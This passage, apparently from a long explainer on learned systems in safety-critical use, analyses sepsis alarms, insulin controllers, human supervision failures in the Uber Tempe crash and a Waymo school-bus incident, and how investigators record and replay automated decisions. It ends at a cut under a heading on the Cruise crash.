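A new laboratory result can wait up to an hour for the next collection, and the alert then waits until somebody opens the chart. A faster network would not shorten either delay. The nurse's answer also silences alerts for that patient for 8 hours after "no infection suspected" and for 12 hours after the other two answers. This spares nurses repeated alerts, but a wrong answer can delay a needed warning by hours.

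The check in step 2 uses conformal prediction, described earlier, to recognise unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed it to catch data-entry errors and missing values as well as unusual cases. Boussina and colleagues reported that it cut false alarms by 75%. But the system may give no warning for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, which is dangerous if staff over-rely on the alarm and assume that no warning means no sepsis.

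### Why most alerts are false

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the prevalence $p$, which is the share of patients who have the disease, and on the alarm's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the alarm flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

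$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured these quantities for the first Epic Sepsis Model in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The alarm had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so

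$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.33 \times 0.07}{0.33 \times 0.07 + 0.17 \times 0.93} = \frac{0.0231}{0.1812} \approx 0.13$$

In 1,000 stays, 70 patients would have sepsis, and the alarm would flag 23 of them. It would also flag 158 patients without sepsis, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | PPV |
|---|---|
| none | 13% |
| sensitivity doubles to 66% | 23% |
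| specificity rises to 95% | 33% |
| prevalence falls to 2% | 4% |

Specificity has such a large effect because 93% of the patients don't have sepsis, and every one of them is a possible false alarm.

The model had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that it had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. The alarm's usefulness is best judged by how often it gave doctors a chance to correct a delay in treatment. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and in 183 of these, about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

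Epic had reported better accuracy. One of the Michigan researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The first Epic model is a logistic regression, not a deep network. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk. Its poor results are therefore little evidence about deep networks in particular, although a deep network trained on the same records could easily go wrong in the same way.

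Frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If an alarm flags 33% of sepsis cases and staff respond to a random 13% of its alerts, it helps with at most about 4% of cases. In San Diego, COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses answered about 94% of them, though they could click on an answer without reassessing the patient.

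### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model can do well in an evaluation by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once the orders enter the record, they raise the model's risk score, and the alarm goes off at 10:20. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation counts the alarm as a correct warning 40 minutes in advance, but the doctor learned nothing from it. The driving network that repeated its previous pedal command used a similar shortcut.

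Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first Epic model for this fault. The model took antibiotics as one of its inputs. They used 77,582 hospital stays and scored the same model three times, each time allowing only predictions made before a certain point:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
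| all, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. To be new information, a warning would therefore usually have to come before the first of those orders, and the last row shows that the model did no better than chance at that stage.

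Copying doctors explains only part of the drop, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. The record contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for the Epic model. By that comparison, more than half of the fall between the last two rows could be due to the harder task. The alarm still performed poorly, and because the task itself is harder, removing antibiotics from the inputs wouldn't have been enough to make it useful.

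### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it isn't a deep network either. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the alarm flagged 60% of sepsis cases:

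| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis rate | AUC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the first at every site and every threshold. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when the researchers counted only predictions made before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, a test the first version had failed. This improvement weakens the case against sepsis alarms that was based on the first version.

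But most alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity, yet its alerts were less often correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The thresholds also vary so much that a hospital copying another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The PPV figures count an alert as correct if sepsis begins at any later point in the stay, which makes them higher than they would be with a time limit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many researchers evaluate sepsis models per patient in this way. Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each prediction separately and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but didn't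 make the remaining ones more accurate.

The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable that early. These patients, whom an alarm can't help, made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

### Whether alarms save lives

An accurate alarm does not help patients if doctors would have treated them just as early without it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of the 11 studies it reviewed had measured effects on care or patients.

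One of the three concerned TREWS, an alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes it as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rather than a deep network. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Waiting reduces the warning time but makes the alerts more accurate. Across five hospitals, staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

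In a 2022 study of those hospitals, Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

All these patients had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. A quick confirmation may also be a sign of something else that helps patients, such as a quiet shift, an experienced nurse or a case of sepsis that was easy to recognise. The researchers adjusted for differences in the records, but records don't capture how busy a nurse was. The study could also understate the benefit of a quick confirmation, since clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients, who are most likely to die.

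Boussina and colleagues compared patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER's introduction. Mortality was 10.3% in the 705 days before and 9.5% in the 145 days after. A statistical model that accounted for the season, the patients' condition and other factors predicted that mortality in the later period would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The researchers therefore estimate that COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

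More than half of that reduction comes from a prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The prediction is reasonable, because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the measured drop between the two periods was 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,152 patients in the later group. The departments also spent six months preparing staff with surveys and teaching sessions, which could have improved care by themselves. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

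The number of alerts gives another reason for doubt. At 235 a month, COMPOSER raised about 1,120 alerts during the study. In earlier work, 20% of its alerts were correct at this threshold, which would make about 225 correct alerts here. If those patients faced the predicted mortality of 11.4%, about 26 of them would have died without the alerts, and the alerts would have had to save 22 of those 26, which is hard to believe. However, the flagged patients may have been much sicker than average, or the alerts more accurate than in the earlier work. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project made staff more aware of sepsis, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

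The group thinks the alert likely worked by speeding up treatment, because patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse gave no answer. But patients whose nurse answered that treatment was already under way also got antibiotics 19 hours sooner than those whose nurse gave no answer. The alert can't have caused treatment that started before the nurse answered it, so the 20-hour difference probably has more to do with which patients looked ill than with the alert's effect.

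Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because they assign the alarm at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two. In one, a single-hospital trial of 598 sepsis patients, an alarm that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

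Boussina and colleagues report that what appears to be the same trial tested the Epic score. If so, a model that ranks patients poorly still helped when a pharmacist followed up its warnings. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist, but hospitals may gain as much from organising how staff respond to warnings as from buying a better model.

The other trial took place at a hospital in Thailand and included 574 patients with sepsis. With a learned alarm, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time was already only 50 minutes without the alarm, which left little delay to remove, and it fell to 46 minutes with the alarm. Together the trials are good evidence that alarms can speed up treatment. They are too small to show whether alarms reduce deaths, and we can't tell from either whether a deep network does better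 than a simpler model.

### When treatment hides a correct warning

A successful alarm can also distort the data that engineers use to judge it. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early, and 30 of the 40 never meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The hospital's data then show 10 cases of sepsis and 90 apparent false alarms. The alarm's positive predictive value appears to be 10%, although 40% of its warnings were justified.

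A model retrained on these data estimates the pattern's risk at only 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the model stops warning about such patients, doctors stop treating them early, and the 30 preventable cases return. A sepsis alarm therefore works in a closed loop, like a self-driving car, but its loop runs through doctors and takes months.

An alert can also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis, because formal definitions rely partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, which the alert may prompt a doctor to place. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels at all four sites, which is mildly reassuring, but a bias in the opposite direction could have hidden an increase.

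The cleanest remedy is to calculate scores for a random group of patients without showing them to anyone, and see who develops sepsis. Withholding the scores is hard to defend once staff believe the alarm saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't test both Epic models silently because the hospitals depended on them for care. Engineers can at least test a new version on records from before the alarm was introduced, but those records become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

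### Planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the agency again. This suits learned models poorly because they may need regular retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

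The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining of a sepsis alarm on data from new hospitals, as long as each version reaches a stated sensitivity and PPV on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. Extending an alarm for adults to newborns would normally require a new application. These rules are stricter than those for cars. Waymo didn't need federal approval before it installed the August 2025 update that caused its school-bus fault.

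The San Diego hospitals have a plan of the same name for COMPOSER. Staff track the typical values of every input and regularly check the model's sensitivity and PPV. If performance falls below a set level, the plan calls for retraining, which had not been necessary when Boussina and colleagues wrote their paper. Such a plan should specify how to count patients who escaped sepsis because of early treatment. If they are counted as false alarms, a model that helps prevent many cases could appear to be failing and be retrained on data that would teach it to stop warning.

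### Controllers that set an insulin dose

Automated insulin delivery systems give doses without a nurse. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The next reading partly reflects the earlier doses. In the hybrid systems that many patients use, the wearer still has to enter meals.

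Insulin cannot be removed once the pump has delivered it, and it keeps working for hours. Too much can lower glucose so far that a person loses consciousness. Designers therefore limit what the algorithm may do, for example with a maximum dose, an allowance for insulin still active in the body and a rule that stops delivery when glucose is low. The algorithm can set any dose within these limits, just as a learned controller can take any action that its shield allows.

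Some of these algorithms use model predictive control, and researchers have trained neural networks to copy them. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) describes a network that Pryor and colleagues tested as part of the AIDANET system. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, about 1/300 the size of the previous version, which makes it much easier to fit on a small device.

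On recorded data, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's dose, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, 0.032 units changes it by less than 2 mg/dL, which is negligible and can be corrected after the next reading. The other 1% of doses matter more. If the pump doses every five minutes, about three doses a day would differ by more than 0.032 units, and the dose limits have to keep those differences harmless.

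The network also had to be tested on people in a closed-loop trial. Six adults used AIDANET for a week and their usual commercial hybrid system for a week, in random order, during their normal lives. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, so many differences between patients don't affect the comparison.

Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 with the usual systems. When participants didn't announce meals, their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7% of the time, or about 16 hours a day. A simplified way of dosing for meals raised this to 70.5%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, or about 23 minutes a day. These results are encouraging for a system that can work without any information about meals, but one week of data from six people is far too little to reveal a rare, dangerous overdose.

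The trial also can't show whether the network controls glucose as well as the algorithm it copies, because the participants' usual systems ran different algorithms. Kovatchev and colleagues had compared the network with the original algorithm in a small randomised crossover trial, published in 2024, and found that they performed about equally well. As with the Furuta pendulum, the network's main advantage is that it needs much less computing than the original.

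A sepsis alarm can be useful even if seven out of eight of its alerts are false, because a nurse and a doctor decide what to do about each one. An insulin controller that was wrong as often would be dangerous within hours, because its wearer is asleep for a third of the day and can't check each dose before the pump delivers it.

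## Human supervision of systems that act in seconds

Even someone who is awake and paid to watch a machine may fail to correct it in time. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Supervision prevents the harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where $t_{\text{available}}$ runs from the moment the supervisor could first see the problem to the deadline.

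A supervisor goes through the same steps as an ordinary driver, but also has to work out whether the car has already detected the danger and is about to respond. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car brakes may run out of time to intervene, but grabbing the wheel whenever a pedestrian comes near the kerb makes the automation pointless.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

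But automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, whereas a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

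Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who must take over within seconds has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

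Her most serious objection was that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She recommended that when people must check a computer's decisions, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow. People can follow neither the methods nor the speed of the tokamak controller described earlier, a neural network that makes 10,000 decisions a second. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

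### How long a takeover lasts

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly by sounding an alert in a driving simulator and timing the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) gives an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 45 mph (72 km/h) travels about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds. In the two earlier braking examples, the brakes had to take hold within 0.26 and 0.8 seconds, so an average takeover would be far too slow for either.

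According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing another visual task. The practice effect is a problem for reliable automation, because a supervisor may go months without needing to intervene.

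The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, which matters most for safety. In the meta-analysis, conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than the mean, and that participants knew they were in an experiment. A safe warning time therefore has to be well above 2.72 seconds.

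A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel before understanding the situation and steering towards another car. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness of the situation looked back at the road sooner, but their awareness did little to help explain how long the full takeover lasted.

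Most of these measurements start with an alert, so they leave out the time a person needs to notice a silent failure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many interventions in ordinary cars with partial automation begin without any request from the car. Its researchers therefore had to time the driver's first action relative to the moment the automation switched off, and that timing can't show when the danger first became visible.

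### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less useful. If a test car needs help once every 20,000 miles and its operator covers 200 miles a shift, the operator will need to intervene about once every 100 shifts.

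Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and they followed wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task. None of the students were professional pilots, but the experiment shows that pairing a person with a good machine doesn't automatically give two independent checks.

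### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed how the driving system had classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
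|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

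The system detected her early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

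At 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car at 43 mph, the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking harder than 7 m/s², fearing that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary stops. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

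The delay greatly increased the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system detected the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had responded instantly, or about 26 mph if they had taken 0.3 seconds.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the manufacturer ran the simulation and assumed perfect sensors. But in a closed-course test by another organisation, the system also avoided the dummy or slowed the car a lot.

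#### What the operator could have done

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging app on a second phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

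The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An attentive driver could have been expected to see Herzberg from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve 74 metres from her. The agency calculated that the operator then had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible. That figure looks cautious, because at the braking police measured for this road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which would leave about 2.6 seconds minus any delay in the brakes.

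Both figures are below the 2.72-second average for takeovers. An operator already watching the road with a foot above the brake, as Uber's rules required, should react faster than that average. But Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, so even a careful operator might have waited for the car to slow down by itself.

#### The company's part

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The change gave the remaining operator more work and removed a colleague who might have noticed her looking down.

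Uber could have noticed too, because every car had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, but their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her performance.

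The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In September 2020, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

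At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. Both points are reasonable. Watching a phone while supervising a test car is a serious failure, and nobody forced her to do it. But the criminal case dealt only with that failure, which was the last of several. Uber had already assigned one person a job that people are known to do badly, disabled the car's own emergency braking and seldom checked whether the person was doing the job.

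### A question about a school bus

In remote assistance, a worker gives a driverless car information or advice but doesn't steer it, so this kind of supervision suits situations where the car can wait. After the collision in Santa Monica, for example, a worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the Waymo directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The Austin case of 12 January 2026, mentioned earlier, also involved a worker in Novi. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children in clear daylight. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the worker replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

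The car had already made the correct decision when the human's answer changed it to a wrong one. There was no emergency, and waiting longer would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute.

The wording of the question also matters because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "no" could have meant either that the worker saw a different kind of bus or that the worker couldn't see any flashing lights. The question also asked for a fact rather than for permission to drive, so the worker may not have realised that the software would treat a "no" as sufficient reason to drive past children. Waymo can blame the worker's wrong answer and the worker can blame the car's decision to drive, but Waymo wrote the question, trained or contracted for the people who answer it, and decided how much weight an answer would carry.

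A hypothetical example shows how a car can give a worker's answer too much weight. Suppose a car asks this question 1,000 times, and in 900 cases the vehicle is a school bus with active signals. If workers answer wrongly 2% of the time, they will say "no" to 18 of the 900 active buses and to 98 of the other 100 vehicles. About one in six of those 116 "no" answers is wrong. A worker who is right 98% of the time is therefore not reliable enough to overrule a car that has good evidence of a school bus.

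If the car needed a "no" from two workers whose mistakes were independent, only about one release in 270 would be wrong. But two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake. A safer rule would let a remote answer keep the car stopped but never release it while its sensors still detected an extended stop arm.

The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its account omits what the worker could see and which answers the screen offered. The agency is also investigating a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

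### Reviewing military targets

In military targeting, the person who reviews a machine's recommendation can be the last check before a strike. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, the review often only confirmed that the target was a man, a check that can't catch a man the system has wrongly marked.

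The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without records of how long reviews took and how often reviewers rejected recommendations. The rejection rate would be more informative, because a long review is no better than a short one if it never changes the decision.

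American policy doesn't set a minimum review time. The Defense Department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, including against attacks that leave very little time to respond. This exemption is realistic for shooting down a missile, but it doesn't justify rushing a decision about a person at home, where the deadline often comes from the army's own schedule.

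### What could help

Driver monitoring is the most direct remedy for the failure in Tempe. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. An alert after three seconds probably would not have saved Herzberg on its own. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact, so if she had responded to such an alert in the average time, she would have taken control only about 0.3 seconds before the collision. But more than 20 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and a supervisor who received that report could have ended the trip. Monitoring is therefore better for removing inattentive operators than for preventing an imminent crash. It also tracks only where operators look, so it can miss one who is facing the road but not paying attention to it.

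Earlier warnings would give people more time. If Uber's car had sounded an alert 4.2 seconds before impact, when it changed its classification of Herzberg for the second time, an operator with an average takeover time would have had just enough room to stop. But test cars often misclassify objects, and if they sounded an alert for every change, operators would soon start to ignore the alerts, as hospital staff have done with frequent alarms.

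Supervisors also need the authority to stop a system without having to prove afterwards that they were right. An operator who expects criticism for an unnecessary stop will wait for more evidence and may miss the deadline. A remote worker would therefore need an easy way to answer "unsure" that keeps the car stationary, at least where that is safe. Companies also have to decide when to stop their whole operation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria should make a company suspend operations once it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars in Austin, although the Tempe crash shows that such drivers need supervision too.

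Training helps with skills that fade. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. But she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, saying that the profession's usual remedies, including training and written procedures, can also add to the problem they are meant to solve. Uber gave its operators three weeks of training and a rule to keep their hands near the wheel, and relied on both while it removed other protections.

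Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She wrote that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Uber moved in this direction after the crash. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and lowered its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed shortens the braking distance by about 70% and gives both the software and the people more time.

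## Finding the cause and deciding who answers for it

A slower car with a second person aboard can still hit someone, and investigators then have to work out why. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB could list how the software had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment because Uber's car had stored that information. Video alone would have shown that the car didn't brake, but not whether the system had missed her, misjudged her path or waited out a programmed delay.

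### What a machine has to record

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need:

- the inputs, meaning everything the model received, such as raw camera and laser data, the map and its own previous command
- the exact software version, including the network's weights, thresholds and settings
- the outputs, from detected objects and predicted paths to the final command and what the brakes then did
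- any overrides by a runtime monitor, an operator or a remote worker, along with what that person could see.

Investigators need the raw inputs because the software's own list of objects leaves out whatever it failed to detect. They also need to know which version was running, because companies replace software quickly. When Waymo filed its first school-bus recall, none of its cars still ran the faulty release. All the records need a common clock, since a half-second error between the camera's timestamps and the brakes' could make events appear in the wrong order.

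Hospital staff keep adding to a patient's record, so investigators judging a sepsis alert need the record as it stood when the model calculated its score.

With these records, engineers can replay the decision by feeding the stored inputs to the stored software. If it produces the same output, they can use the replay for experiments. Suppose a car failed to brake for a person in a dark coat. Engineers can brighten the coat in the recorded images, leave everything else alone and run the software again. If the software now signals the car to brake, the car failed to brake because the coat was dark.

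Replay has limits. It may not reproduce the decision exactly, because the frame a program processed can depend on how busy the processor was. The network may also react to signs of editing in an altered image. A replay can reliably show only the first action that would have changed. After that, the car and the people around it would have moved differently, so engineers need a simulator and assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

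A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that influenced a network's output most, but some popular methods produce maps that can't explain what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, showed that these methods draw nearly the same map after someone replaces the network's trained weights with random ones.

Driving models that write out their reasoning have a similar problem, because the text is another output and may have little to do with how the car is driven. If a model writes that it slowed down for a cyclist, engineers can remove the cyclist from the images and replay the scene. If the car still slows down, the explanation was wrong. Explanations can still help engineers choose which input to alter, but the evidence comes from the replay.

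### The Cruise crash

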